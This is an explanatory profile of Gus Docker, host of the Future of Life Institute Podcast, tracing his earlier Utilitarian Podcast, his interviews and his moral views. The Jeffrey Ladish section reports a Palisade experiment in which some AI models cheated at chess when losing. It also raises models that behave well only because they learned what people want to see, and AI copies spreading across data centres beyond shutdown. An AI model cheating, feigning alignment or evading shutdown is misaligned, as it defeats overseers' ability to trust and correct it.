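# Gus Docker, host of the Future of Life Institute Podcast

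## Who is Gus Docker, and what did Docker do before joining the Future of Life Institute?

Gus Docker hosts and directs the Future of Life Institute Podcast, a long-form interview programme on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and other powerful technologies. The podcast is produced by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that funds research and campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. Before joining FLI, Docker spent about a year and a half running an independent show, the Utilitarian Podcast, which featured mostly long conversations with philosophers and scientists. Its transcripts and episode notes are the best evidence of how Docker worked in those years.

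Much less is on record about Docker's education. According to the Future of Life Institute's two-sentence staff biography, *Gus Docker*, Docker went to the University of Copenhagen, taking both computer science and philosophy, and is involved with the group Effective Altruism Denmark. The institute's *About* page for the podcast also mentions the Copenhagen background, but neither page gives a degree or a year. A listing for a later interview with Docker, *Existential Hope*, repeats the staff biography almost word for word, so all of this information comes from Docker's employer, and presumably from Docker.

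Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. Utilitarianism, which gave Docker's first show its name, is the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, counting everyone's equally. The two overlap, but a person can hold one without the other. The economist Bryan Caplan, one of Docker's guests, rejects utilitarianism but still thinks charity money should go wherever it helps most. Existential risk, a term that recurs in Docker's interviews, means a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. It matters a great deal to utilitarians who count the wellbeing of people not yet born, since extinction would prevent those people from ever living.

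### The Utilitarian Podcast

Docker's own feed for the show, *Utilitarian*, has fourteen episodes, dated from 29 August 2020 to 11 March 2022. Chartable, a podcast directory, lists fifteen. The extra one is *Ending Aging*, a March 2021 interview with Aubrey de Grey, a gerontologist who argues that medicine could repair the damage that causes ageing. The fourteen episodes in the feed total about 33 hours, and ten of them run between roughly two hours and three and a quarter. The shortest is half an hour. The longest is over four hours and opens with an hour-long lecture by the guest.

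The first guest was Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, a philosopher whose book *The Feeling of Value* is about metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true. Rawlette argues that some experiences are good or bad in themselves because of how they feel, and that this gives morality an objective basis. In this view, people know that suffering is bad because they feel its badness directly. A listener commented under the Utilitarian Podcast's post about the episode on the Effective Altruism Forum, reporting a change from "quite low" confidence in the theory to "hmm, ok, maaaaybe". Docker replied that Rawlette's metaethics had been a strong influence, and recommended the doctoral thesis behind the book.

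That influence helps explain some of the later interviews. If value lies in how experiences feel, the science of pleasure is relevant to ethics. In March 2021, Docker interviewed Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, and asked how wanting a thing differs from liking it, whether one can want without liking, and whether all pleasures share a basis in the brain. The episode lasts under an hour, and Docker explained in a forum comment (*All of Gus Docker's Comments + Replies*) that Berridge's time had been limited. Docker also hoped to have more scientists of pleasure and pain on the show. Two months earlier, Docker had interviewed Andrés Gómez Emilsson of the Qualia Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies consciousness. Docker's notes for that episode mention critical questions, such as whether consciousness is too vague to study and how far researchers can rely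 on people's reports of their own experience. Docker also encourages listeners to donate to the institute in the same notes, so Docker was at most a sympathetic critic.

Other episodes dealt with the far future. In October 2020, Anders Sandberg talked with Docker for three hours about mind-uploading, self-replicating space probes, how large a civilisation could grow, and whether humanity should settle ethics before spreading through the universe. In July 2021, Joseph Carlsmith, then a research analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, discussed whether people could create a utopia and how much computing power the human brain has. When announcing that episode of the Utilitarian Podcast, Docker also launched a website with full transcripts of selected episodes and thanked a donor, James Evans, for paying for them.

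AI came up often, though no episode title in the feed mentions it. Docker and Sandberg discussed scenarios for artificial general intelligence, AI assistants and the poetry of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released that year. Docker discussed machine consciousness with the philosopher Simon Rosenqvist. He also talked with Krister Bykvist, who works on how to act when unsure which moral theory is right, and they touched on whether that work might be useful for AI safety. The fullest treatment was probably the two-hour interview in November 2021 with Magnus Vinding, co-founder of the Center for Reducing Suffering, who was sceptical of the more sudden disaster scenarios. Docker's forum title for the episode, given in *Gus Docker*, includes the phrase "why AI progress is likely to be gradual and distributed", and the episode notes include a reading list against "AI FOOM", the idea that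 an AI could improve itself explosively.

The last episode was also the least philosophical. Docker had announced a recording date of 9 March 2022 with Samo Burja, founder of the geopolitical analysis firm Bismarck Analysis, and the interview appeared two days later, about two weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They discussed sanctions, European rearmament, possible diplomatic settlements and how to avoid nuclear war. Docker justified the subject on the forum by noting that effective altruists work on both avoiding nuclear war and US–China relations. Docker also defended Burja against criticism that he had forecast the war badly. The only forecast Docker knew of was that Russia would occupy Kyiv and at least 70% of Ukraine by day 50, which had not yet come. Docker hoped the forecast would be wrong, and it was, as Russia never took Kyiv.

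Between September and December 2021, the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects in the effective altruism community, gave Docker $54,000 for general support of the podcast. Chi Nguyen, a guest manager at the fund, evaluated the grant. Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues reported to donors in *September-December 2021* that the money was for Docker's work and some equipment. They cited the Sandberg, Berridge and Rawlette episodes as past work. They noted that effective altruism "is not the same as utilitarian thinking", but said they funded the show because its topics were relevant to both.

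Getting the grant was no great distinction, because the fund accepted 78.5% of applications in that period and just under 71% in the periods on either side. Its managers attributed the higher rate mostly to a large number of university groups. Docker's grant was larger than average, though, as the round's 68 grants averaged about $36,000. A maker of YouTube videos got $65,500 in the same round towards twelve months' salary, so Docker's grant may have been meant to cover most of a year, although the managers stated no term. Docker released three more episodes after the end of 2021.

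### Questioning Bryan Caplan

In two of those three, Docker interviewed a guest and argued with them at some length. The interview with Bryan Caplan, a professor of economics at George Mason University, came out on 22 February 2022 and lasts seventy minutes. Caplan argues for open borders, meaning that anyone may take a job anywhere, and for far lighter regulation of housing. In the Utilitarian Podcast transcript, Docker admits that it is hard to find an objection Caplan has not already answered in print.

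Docker first let Caplan make the case for open borders. Caplan said that a migrant from Haiti to the United States can earn ten or twenty times as much, and that economists typically estimate open borders would double world production. Docker accepted this for the sake of argument, then asked why anyone should work on an idea so unlikely to pass when they could campaign for 25 percent more skilled migrants. Caplan answered that modest proposals already have plenty of defenders and that big ideas are more interesting.

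Docker next asked whether people should be slow to change even without a clear argument against a radical idea, because they might have missed something. Caplan accepted this as a reasonable default for someone who has not yet heard the arguments, but thought it was a reason to scrutinize radical ideas closely rather than reject them. Docker returned to the worry a little later, when they were comparing a million dollars spent on malaria nets with the same money spent on improving economic policy in poor countries. He was afraid that outsiders would lack local knowledge and do unintended harm. Caplan suggested starting with the most plainly bad policies, such as rules that make it hard to put up tall buildings in India, and hiring someone who knows the country. This is a better answer than his first, because he concedes that ignorance is a real problem and proposes a way to limit it.

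Docker then raised two objections to Caplan's whole outlook. The first concerned automation. He asked whether the government should give everyone an income if AIs and robots outcompeted people in almost any job, including teaching and researching economics. Caplan replied that history doesn't support the worry, because machines have destroyed particular jobs for centuries while full employment has generally survived. Docker noted that workers had already moved from fields to factories to offices, and asked where they would go if machines could do everything. Caplan allowed that this was no longer a question about history, but said that a person a tenth as productive as a robot could still earn a tenth as much, which might be a fortune in such a rich world. Even if human wages fell to zero, as the wages of most horses have, he argued that many people would still own land or shares, so a universal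 payment would waste money and aid should go to those who need it.

Docker checked that this meant rejecting universal basic income and moved on, but he could have pressed further. A tenth of a robot's earnings is a fortune only if robots stay expensive. If they become cheap to build and run, competition could push pay for the same work below what a person needs to live on. Caplan's fallback, targeted aid, would then have to support everyone who lives by wages, and the dispute over a universal payment would be largely about how to administer the aid.

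The second objection was about extinction. Docker argued that engineered pandemics or unsafe AI could kill billions, and that protection against them is a public good, which no single country has enough reason to pay for, so the world needs a government that can supply it. Docker then brought up Caplan's own paper on totalitarianism and asked how to weigh the dangers a world government would prevent against the danger that it would become tyrannical.

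Caplan thought that creating a world government would probably take a third world war, which he considered a decisive objection. Historically, the main check on tyranny has been other countries, which compete with it, make it look bad by comparison and give its people somewhere to flee. Without them, the risk of a lasting tyranny rises from slight to at least medium, and such a regime might survive for thousands of years. Caplan also thought it strange to worry about AI or engineered pandemics while nuclear missiles exist, and suspected that people prefer the newer dangers because they are more entertaining to discuss.

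Docker asked whether this scepticism arose because such events have no reference class, a set of similar past cases from which to estimate a probability. Caplan said they did have one, fanciful scenarios in general. Human flight and the moon landing came true, while immortality and invisibility did not, and most such dreams fail. This is a weak reference class because it lumps magic together with engineering, but Docker did not challenge it. Caplan gave a more useful answer when Docker asked whether prediction markets could estimate the chance of various disasters. He said a market price implying a 10% chance of very serious AI risk would "change my mind a lot".

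In the last long exchange, Docker defended utilitarianism against Caplan's "argument from conscience", after summarising it and asking whether the summary was fair. The argument is that even the most scrupulous utilitarians do not give away all their surplus wealth, and since they otherwise do what they think right, they must not really believe the theory. Docker answered that trying to maximise wellbeing at every moment may defeat itself, and that nobody rejects a cosmological theory because the universe it describes would take too long to explore. Caplan replied that the issue was whether the duty seems real to people when they think about it, not how much effort it takes, and that there are well-known cases where it does not seem real. Caplan gave the example of Hitler, whose suffering seemed to Caplan to be a good thing.

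Docker would not accept intuitions about such cases as evidence, and held that people experience the badness of pain directly, much as they experience a colour. This is close to Rawlette's view. In response to the Hitler case, Docker asked Caplan to imagine Hitler's pain with no further effects on anyone. Caplan pointed out that this was itself a thought experiment, the method Docker had just rejected. A few minutes later Caplan asked whether it would matter if a prediction market showed that people will not be utilitarians in a hundred years. Docker said it would lower Docker's confidence in the theory, but then limited this to a future in which people had become better informed and more rational. Caplan found it odd that Docker could be swayed by a prediction market but not by moral counterexamples.

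### The same question from the other side

Twenty days before the Caplan episode, Docker released an interview with Neil Sinhababu, a utilitarian philosopher in Singapore who wants a world government. Docker began by explaining why human technology is the main concern. Humanity has survived for about 200,000 years, so the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes must be low, and most of the danger has to come from new things such as engineered pandemics, AI and nuclear war.

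In the Utilitarian Podcast transcript, Sinhababu argued that some government or company will eventually accept a small chance of killing everyone in return for a large advantage. Sinhababu imagined a state taking a one-in-a-hundred risk of this kind. A hundred such risks, if independent, carry about a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe. Only a regulator above all states could stop everyone from taking these risks, and Sinhababu wanted a democratic one, which the last dictators would join in exchange for wealth and safety.

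Caplan's paper on totalitarianism came up again, but this time the guest, Sinhababu, disagreed with it. Docker asked what would happen to a citizen who disliked the world government and had no other country to move to, and whether advanced surveillance could keep a bad regime in power for good. Sinhababu did not see how such surveillance would start, since voters with a secret ballot would throw out a government that spied on them too much. Docker then described how it might start. A liberal world government sets up an agency to scan everyone's messages for genetic sequences that could become deadly viruses. The agency's staff want funding and promotion, so they have to keep finding threats, and their definition of a threat expands. Eventually, leaders who dislike criticism have a secret police they can use. Docker did not know how credible this story was.

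The objection is still a good one, because tyranny could result without anyone intending it, and the first step is exactly what a government founded to prevent extinction would be expected to take. Sinhababu proposed checks and balances like those some countries use to control their police and armies, but admitted to having no immediate solution for an agency that abused its powers quietly. Sinhababu's more fundamental reply was that humanity would not survive the coming centuries without a world government anyway, so the risk of tyranny was worth taking. That argument depends on the extinction risk being as high as Sinhababu believed, which Caplan denied.

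Docker also worried that a single government would leave no room to try different systems and learn which work. Sinhababu would leave most matters to local governments and go slowly on the few that could end the world. Docker reported being "genuinely undecided" to Sinhababu, a supporter of world government. Docker had argued against the idea in their conversation and would soon make the case for it to an opponent.

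## How did Docker come to host the FLI Podcast, and how does the programme work?

Docker's first episode as host of the FLI Podcast came out on 6 October 2022. In the transcript, the Future of Life Institute's *Philip Reiner on Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2022), Docker opens by saying "I'm the new host". FLI doesn't seem to have announced the appointment separately, so the episode's release is the best date for when Docker started. The Institute for Security and Technology, Reiner's employer, also named Docker as host in its notice of the interview, *Philip Reiner on Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*.

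The podcast was about seven years old by then. Ariel Conn, one of the earlier hosts, introduces an episode on AI and nuclear weapons in a Future of Life Institute transcript. Lucas Perry had taken over by June 2020, when a listener's review on the institute's Apple Podcasts page praised Perry by name. Perry's last episode before the change, *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, appeared on 4 March 2022 and features two of the AI company's founders.

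FLI then released no episodes for seven months. Docker's last Utilitarian Podcast episode came out a week after the Amodei interview, so both shows stopped releasing episodes at almost the same time. Neither Docker nor FLI appears to have explained the gap. FLI had linked to a vacancy for a podcast producer as early as July 2021, in the notes for an episode on climate change, but no evidence connects Docker to that vacancy.

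The first guest, Philip Reiner, had worked at the White House and the Pentagon, and he explained the systems that governments use to control their nuclear weapons. Docker asked whether a state that upgrades these systems pushes its rivals to do the same, and whether a state could make them safer without making them more capable. He suggested that better communication between nuclear states was "an almost pure good", then asked whether it could have downsides. Reiner thought it reduced risk, but said that politicians had at times used the US–Soviet hotline to manipulate each other.

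### The format

The Future of Life Institute lists Docker as "Podcast Host & Director" but does not explain what the directing involves. Docker normally interviews one guest at a time. For the first thirty weeks, the podcast's feed had a new episode every Thursday. Docker's 28 episodes in that period had a median length of about 50 minutes and featured only 13 guests, because many appeared two or three weeks in a row. Later, Docker usually gave each guest a single, longer episode. Between 7 November 2025 and 12 June 2026, the median interview lasted about 72 minutes, and a new item came out about every eleven days.

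FLI nevertheless describes the show as weekly on the podcast's home page, *Conversations with far-sighted thinkers*. The show came closer to a weekly schedule in autumn 2026, with ten episodes between 23 September and 2 December.

Episodes now come out as video and audio, and open with a short preview. The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s own feed has notes on each guest, links to the guest's work and timed chapters. FLI credits an outside production company, aipodcast.ing, in the notes. On its page about the podcast, FLI says the show's purpose is to discuss the risks and opportunities of powerful technologies and "what we can do to shape their impact for the better", and describes the podcast as part of a mission that includes policy advocacy.

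The number of episodes Docker has made is harder to establish. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists 23 pages of items under Docker's name. Page 12 has eleven items, which suggests about 250 in total, but these include 2021 episodes from before Docker arrived, such as one on saving the ozone layer. FLI seems to have put Docker's name on most of the archive.

The directory Play Podcasts allows a better estimate. By 12 June 2026 it listed 269 episodes in the Future of Life Institute's feed. The list runs to six pages, and the third starts at April 2023, so roughly 130 episodes date from Docker's time.

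Docker did not host all of those episodes. Emilia Javorsky, who directs FLI's Futures Program, interviewed the scientist Sean Ekins about AI drug discovery in two episodes in January 2023. In February 2026, FLI reposted a conversation with Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of the AI safety training programme MATS, from Nathan Labenz's podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*. In March 2026, it released a 163-minute audio version of Javorsky's essay on AI and cancer.

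### From nuclear winter to AI agents

Docker spent the first month mostly on nuclear war. Brian Toon followed Reiner on 13 October 2022, and Alan Robock appeared a week later. Both discussed nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy then discussed AI for three weeks, starting with forecasts of when it might transform the world.

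Docker continued to cover some of the old show's topics. Anders Sandberg, who had been a guest on the Utilitarian Podcast, joined him again in December to discuss ChatGPT, the limits of physics and the value of the future. In March 2023 Tobias Baumann discussed whether digital minds could suffer on a vast scale. The podcast also covered the economist Robin Hanson's theory about when humanity will meet aliens.

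By early 2023, AI was the podcast's main subject, and Docker was willing to spend hours on technical work. That February, Neel Nanda explained mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network, in two one-hour episodes, and returned for a shorter round of quick questions. On 30 March and 6 April, Lennart Heim discussed how researchers can forecast AI progress from computer hardware and how governments might control access to it. Nuclear war still came up occasionally. In spring 2024, the Future of Life Institute's feed included an interview with the journalist Annie Jacobsen, who described how such a war could unfold second by second.

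In 2025 many guests talked about how to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can do. Allison Duettmann discussed cooperation with future AIs in an 11 April episode, and on 15 August Benjamin Todd gave advice on preparing for AGI. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to the Future of Life Institute's notes, Soares argued for an international ban on research towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

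In 2022 a typical episode title was "Alan Robock on Nuclear Winter, Famine, and Geoengineering". By 2026 FLI was using titles like "Why AI Is Not a Normal Technology (with Peter Wildeford)", which present the guest's conclusion as settled.

That interview, from 29 April 2026, was about forecasting. Wildeford argued that AI is neither a bubble nor a normal technology, and Docker asked about unemployment, cyber capabilities and when AI might forecast better than people. In an episode on evaluation twelve days earlier, Carina Prunkl, a researcher at the French institute Inria, discussed why systems that solve hard mathematics problems still fail at simple tasks, and why pre-release tests often miss how a system behaves in the real world.

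Other 2026 episodes covered AI's effects on personal relationships, a subject Docker had discussed only briefly during the first thirty weeks. On 12 June, Claire Boine described how companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend or partner, can encourage dependence through their design and pricing. Zak Stein had discussed similar issues in March, and Sherry Turkle did so in October.

In November 2026 the podcast covered swarms, large numbers of AI agents acting together. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, was the guest on 13 November and discussed what swarms of rogue bots reveal about losing control. Connor Leahy was the guest on 25 November and discussed an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

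Docker probably conducted these interviews, but FLI's pages for the autumn episodes *Visualizing Moloch* (29 September) and *The Trillion-Dollar AI Race to Replace Us (with Garrison Lovely)* (13 October) do not name a host. Neither does the page for the most recent episode, *Give AI Rights, Lose Control Forever* (2 December), with Anthony Aguirre, FLI's chief executive. That episode may not be an ordinary interview, since its title lacks the usual "with" before the guest's name.

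### Questioning Jeffrey Ladish

In early 2025, Docker interviewed Jeffrey Ladish for the Future of Life Institute's *Why AIs Misbehave and How We Could Lose Control (with Jeffrey Ladish)*. Ladish works at Palisade Research, which studies how people might lose control of AI systems, and he said that companies were very close to building systems nobody could control. Docker first asked what Palisade does and what situation the world is in. He then took the position of friends and family who use a chatbot for work or study and feel entirely in charge ("If I want the model to stop, I just press stop"), and asked how people get from there to losing control. Ladish answered that companies are trying to build agents, which are more like remote workers than chatbots. A user would hand over a task and come back hours later to find that the agent had done two days' work.

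Docker spent most of the next twelve minutes on what AI was still bad at. He asked why systems that seem brilliant fail at basic tasks, where companies would get the data to train a system for work that takes a month, and why Palisade or OpenAI couldn't just hire a model if models beat nearly all competitive programmers. The last question was the best, because Ladish had used those programming scores to show how fast AI was improving.

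Ladish conceded that the models of the time did well on tasks lasting a few hours and badly on tasks lasting days, but he expected this to change. He argued that generals and business leaders carry out plans that take decades, without ever having practised on that scale, because they generalise from shorter tasks. This comparison shows only that some minds can generalise in this way. His other argument, that AI systems had gone from tasks of minutes to tasks of hours in about a year, was better evidence.

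Docker then asked why AIs would turn against people, and why ordinary controls would not be enough, since a board can fire an AI chief executive and people can shut down a factory if they dislike what it makes. Ladish answered the question about controls first. He said a capable system could run as millions of copies, think faster than people and spread to data centres in several countries, where nobody could easily switch it off.

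This is a reasonable answer about a system that has already escaped. It's less convincing for the gradual handover Ladish described earlier, in which people still formally own the companies and approve the decisions. Docker didn't point this out, but he brought Ladish back to the other half of the question, which was why AIs would turn on people at all.

Ladish's evidence was a Palisade experiment in which some AI models cheated when they were losing at chess. Docker asked how the researchers knew what the models were thinking, and Ladish said they had the models write out their plans. Newer versions had not cheated, and Ladish did not know why. Docker's hopeful explanation was that the more advanced models had understood they were supposed to win within the rules. Ladish thought this "totally possible" but only slightly reassuring, since a model might also behave well because it had learned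 what people want to see, and the two are hard to tell apart from outside.

Docker raised doubts from the first few minutes of the episode, although the chapter called "Skepticism about AI progress" is the last of fourteen and starts after more than 75 minutes. Mostly, Docker asked for a missing step in the argument, heard the answer and moved on. In the Caplan interview, by contrast, Docker had defended a position against the guest.

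### Independence from FLI

FLI produces the podcast, employs its host and campaigns on AI policy, so it has an interest in what guests say. In a May 2026 interview, Aguirre took a position close to FLI's own campaigns. According to FLI's notes, he opposed racing to build AI that replaces people and argued for purpose-built tools under human control, with legal liability and international cooperation.

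The guest list is one way to test the show's independence. The show released 18 interviews between 7 November 2025 and 12 June 2026, excluding the Kidd repost and the audio essay. The table sorts the guests by their jobs and by the arguments that FLI attributes to them in its episode notes and summaries.

| Guests' relation to FLI's position | Number | Guests |
|---|---|---|
| Work for FLI or its sister organisation, the Future of Life Foundation | 3 | Aguirre, Javorsky, Sourbut |
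| Argue for tighter control of AI or its makers, or work for groups concerned with its risks | 9 | Adler, Ang, Boine, Johnston, Koch, Miotti, Stein, Toscano, Wildeford |
| Study AI's risks or effects without an obvious campaign | 6 | Ammann, Bullock, Cheng, Duvenaud, MacAskill, Prunkl |
| Argue that the dangers are exaggerated or that AI needs less control | 0 | None |

Some of these placings are debatable. Wildeford, for instance, is both a forecaster and head of policy at an advocacy group. But moving a few people between the second and third rows would still leave the table without a critic. The closest is probably Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher who warned against locking in rules too early but still wanted governments to prepare for very advanced AI.

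FLI's own people became more prominent in the autumn. None of Docker's 13 guests in the first thirty weeks came from FLI, and one of them, Hanson, is a well-known sceptic about imminent danger from AI. But three of the last four episodes up to 2 December featured the institute's leaders Meia Chita-Tegmark, Max Tegmark and Aguirre. The other featured Leahy, who had discussed slowing down and regulating AI on the show in 2023. Perry had also interviewed FLI staff, usually about the institute's grants and contests.

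So few opponents appear on the show that listeners depend on Docker to raise objections. Docker does so with Ladish, and chapter headings suggest the same of other episodes. The Robock episode has a chapter on scepticism about nuclear winter, one of the Cotra episodes has a chapter on how Cotra could be wrong, and the Bullock interview has one on whether the proposal is too convenient for the industry. Aguirre's May interview has no such heading, but headings are weak evidence, since Docker could have challenged Aguirre under any of them.

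A host who raises good objections is still a poor substitute for a guest who believes them. An opponent would have kept asking Ladish about the board and the AI chief executive, for example, until he answered for the gradual case. The programme also sometimes goes beyond discussion. When Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argued for a global ban on superintelligence in February 2026, FLI added links to tools for contacting lawmakers. FLI is open about its advocacy, but it does not appear to have published who chooses the guests or whether Docker can refuse one.

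Few opinions of Docker's interviewing have been published, and there seems to be no substantial criticism of it. In January 2023, an Apple Podcasts listener praised a "science-smart interviewer" who "asks very good questions", but did not name Docker, and Javorsky conducted two of that month's episodes. In late summer 2025, nearly three years after Docker took over, the reviews on FLI's podcast page, *Latest Episodes*, still praised Lucas Perry.

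## What has Docker said about AI and the future?

Interviewers often voice ideas they don't hold, so Docker's questions are a poor guide to his opinions. It is fair to take a statement as his view when he uses phrases like "I think" or "for me". FLI's description of the programme doesn't necessarily reflect his views.

In an interview with Esben Kran, co-director of the AI safety group Apart Research, Docker gave a modest view of his own and, within a minute or so, raised one that some listeners might hold. The transcript, the Future of Life Institute's *AGI Security*, seems to date from 2025. Kran wanted to protect society from dangerous AI by spreading the defences across many computers and organisations, and gave the internet as a model. Docker replied that for him it was "kind of an open question" how secure the internet is. He then said that some listeners might want "strict government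 control" and a secret effort like the Manhattan Project, and asked Kran to explain why the distributed approach was the way forward.

Docker was raising an objection on his listeners' behalf and asking Kran to answer it, much as he spoke for friends and family in the Ladish interview. Quoted alone, the remark about listeners could make him seem to support a secret government programme, and the request to Kran could make him seem to oppose one.

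### The Foresight interview

In January 2024 Docker was a guest on the podcast of Existential Hope, a project that collects positive scenarios for the future. The project is run by the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies. Beatrice Erkers and Allison Duettmann host the podcast, and Duettmann was later a guest on Docker's own show. Docker's 47-minute episode, Foresight Institute's *Beyond Survival* (2024), came out on 26 January. Foresight's website lists it under June 2024, perhaps because Foresight added it there later.

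According to the Foresight Institute's one-paragraph summary of the conversation, Docker is excited about the future's potential despite "the ongoing threat of existential risks from AI". He finds the technology of the far future hard to imagine, and compares the gap between then and now to the gap between the Stone Age and today. The summary is in Foresight's words, so it is better evidence of his general outlook than of the details of his views.

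If that comparison is right, people should distrust detailed forecasts of the far future, including hopeful ones. A Stone Age forecaster would have had no idea of a computer, let alone when one would be built. Docker's own hopes are mostly about what people will experience, which is sensible because even Stone Age people knew about misery and enjoyment.

Docker hopes for technologies that would let people have more varied experiences and explore consciousness. He also hopes for better mental health. Foresight reports that he "foresees a major positive shift", after which people could easily manage and improve their own mental well-being. They would be both happy and productive, and society would benefit too. Foresight doesn't say when or how he expects this to happen.

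Combining happiness with productivity may be the hardest part, because people who could feel content at will might stop doing much. Docker asked Kent Berridge about a related problem in 2021, when they discussed the difference between wanting and liking. If the brain handles the two separately, a treatment might make people enjoy life more without making them less motivated. It is unclear whether Docker had this in mind in 2024.

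It is also unclear what part he expects AI to play. Foresight's summary mentions AI only as a danger, although very capable AI would be an obvious way to develop such treatments faster.

### Pleasure, pain and the meaning of "wrong"

The interest in experience fits a moral theory that Docker had explained two years earlier, in a February 2022 Utilitarian Podcast interview with Neil Sinhababu. There he offered his "own take" on the foundations of utilitarianism, a view he credited to Sharon Hewitt Rawlette and said he had extended.

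The theory starts from how people acquire moral concepts. Docker holds that people learn what badness is by feeling pain and what goodness is by feeling pleasure, so pain doesn't just happen to be bad. He treats other moral ideas, such as the virtue of a person or the justice of an institution, as secondary, and thinks philosophers can build them from pleasure and pain. He also regards guilt and horror as complex feelings that involve pleasure and pain.

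Sinhababu asked what calling an action wrong means on this view. Docker answered that it means the action "will not maximize the balance of pleasure over pain" over the remaining lifetime of the universe. He admitted that this makes it incredibly difficult to know whether an action is wrong, and described ethics as an enormous empirical investigation.

Almost everything anyone does is wrong by this standard, because some other action would nearly always have turned out better. Docker seemed to relax it a moment later, when he said that "murder is wrong" means that murder will cause much more pain than pleasure. An action can pass that test and still be far worse than the best alternative. He did not say which standard he preferred.

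Sinhababu agreed that pleasure is good and pain is bad, but doubted that this is part of what "good" and "bad" mean. He compared people who reject utilitarianism to alchemists who thought water was a simple substance. The alchemists were wrong, but they understood the word "water" and could not have found their mistake by consulting a dictionary. If "wrong" meant what Docker said, thinking carefully about the word should have settled the matter long ago.

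Docker thought this was a strong argument and asked why Plato hadn't worked it out. He answered that people easily project the value of an experience onto whatever caused it. A worshipper who has a pleasurable religious experience may conclude that the religious figure is good in itself, when the good thing is really the pleasure. This plausibly explains how people go wrong about value, but it doesn't show that they have misunderstood a word, which was Sinhababu's point. Docker said he had no firm judgment about which of them was right.

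They also differed in how far they took the theory. Sinhababu hopes for a future where everyone might live in an "experience machine", which would give people great pleasure while cutting them off from reality. Docker neither accepted nor rejected that future. His definition of wrongness gives him little basis for objecting if the machines would produce the most pleasure. It also makes the varied experiences he looked forward to in 2024 valuable only to the extent that they add pleasure or reduce pain. Foresight does not report whether he still saw them that way.

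Docker also had a larger ambition, which he half-jokingly called "mistaken" and "youthful", to make morality a science. Physics, biology, brain research and economics would all help people work out how to do the most good, and scientists would use that goal to decide what to study first. He thought this would require researchers to take consciousness seriously and explain it through something more basic, rather than deny that it exists.

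Later that month, he gave Bryan Caplan a more modest account of his interest, saying on the Utilitarian Podcast that he was trying to systematise ethics and predict what people will find right and wrong in a hundred years. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded modern utilitarianism, had predicted many of today's moral concerns, and Docker thought this might count in utilitarianism's favour. This reasoning also explains why he was willing to let a prediction market lower his confidence in the theory.

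Caplan called this "a totally different standard", and he was right, because a theory could predict future opinion perfectly and still be false if future people were mistaken. Caplan also doubted Bentham's record, pointing to the decades in which communist governments took farmers' land, which he thought Bentham would have strongly opposed. Docker's later condition, that people must first become better informed and more rational, helps with both objections but makes the prediction much harder to check.

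Docker had held some version of the theory for a while. A listener to the Utilitarian Podcast's July 2021 interview with Joseph Carlsmith commented under the podcast's post that they related to Docker's "perspective on grounding value in our experiences". Docker does not seem to have restated or withdrawn the theory since joining FLI.

His views on effective altruism from the same period were more practical. He told Sinhababu that avoiding dogmatism should be a main focus of the movement, since a community with shared values can motivate people strongly even when the values are wrong. He also thought the movement had benefited from staying fairly apolitical, because people of different politics could join. He was sceptical of the case against utilitarians having children. He accepted that persuading people spreads utilitarian values more effectively than raising children does, but worried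 that most people would reject a movement known for asking its members not to have children.

### AI risk and AI progress

Docker's clearest statement that AI could cause human extinction also comes from the Sinhababu interview. He made it while arguing that, because humanity has survived for 200,000 years, natural dangers must be small and most of the risk comes from new technology.

The arithmetic supports Docker on natural dangers. If they had a one in 10,000 chance of ending humanity each year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be about two in a billion, so the true yearly risk is almost certainly much lower. But humanity's long survival before AI existed is no evidence about how dangerous AI is. Docker's argument is a reason to look at new technologies first, but it doesn't show whether the risk from any of them is large.

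Docker doesn't appear to have publicly stated a probability of catastrophe from AI or a date by which he expects AGI. He did tell Caplan, however, that crowdsourced estimates of the risk of various disasters would be "a very valuable thing to have".

Docker has said more about what existing systems can do. In an early 2025 interview with Jeffrey Ladish, he said that OpenAI's deep research tool, which searches the web and writes a report with citations, was almost at undergraduate level when researching a narrow question. He also said that the move to real agents would be "much more radical than that", according to the Future of Life Institute's transcript. Both were his own comments, made while Ladish was explaining how agents differ from chatbots.

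When he asked why companies still hired programmers, he also gave an opinion, that there must be a gap between high test scores and the work programmers do. So he expected agents to bring a large change but doubted that test scores measured how close it was, and these opinions don't amount to a forecast.

### Government, surveillance and a pause

In 2022, Docker was undecided about world government. He told Sinhababu that a liberal, democratic one would "definitely be an improvement for billions of people", but feared that its virus-monitoring agency might become a secret police. About three years later, he returned to the same worry.

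Docker was in a similar position with Kran. He said that individuals can only do so much to protect themselves if society is crumbling around them, so people would have to solve the problem of AI attacks collectively. To him, this seemed to need government-scale effort, and perhaps funding. A few minutes later, he warned that attempts to monitor AI development risked "creating a system of surveillance, especially when we involve governments".

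The second remark is weaker evidence than the first, since Docker was also introducing a theme from Kran's own essay on AI security. Still, it closely resembles the fear he had raised with Sinhababu, when no such essay had prompted him. Kran's answer was to build safeguards into many separate systems, as encryption now protects ordinary web traffic without a central authority reading it. Docker raised his doubts about the internet in response to that proposal, so neither approach seems to have fully convinced him.

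Docker takes no position in these remarks on particular laws or on whether companies should pause AI development. FLI's position is much clearer. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*, reported on an October 2025 open letter that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is reliably safe and controllable. FLI published the letter and polled the public on the question.

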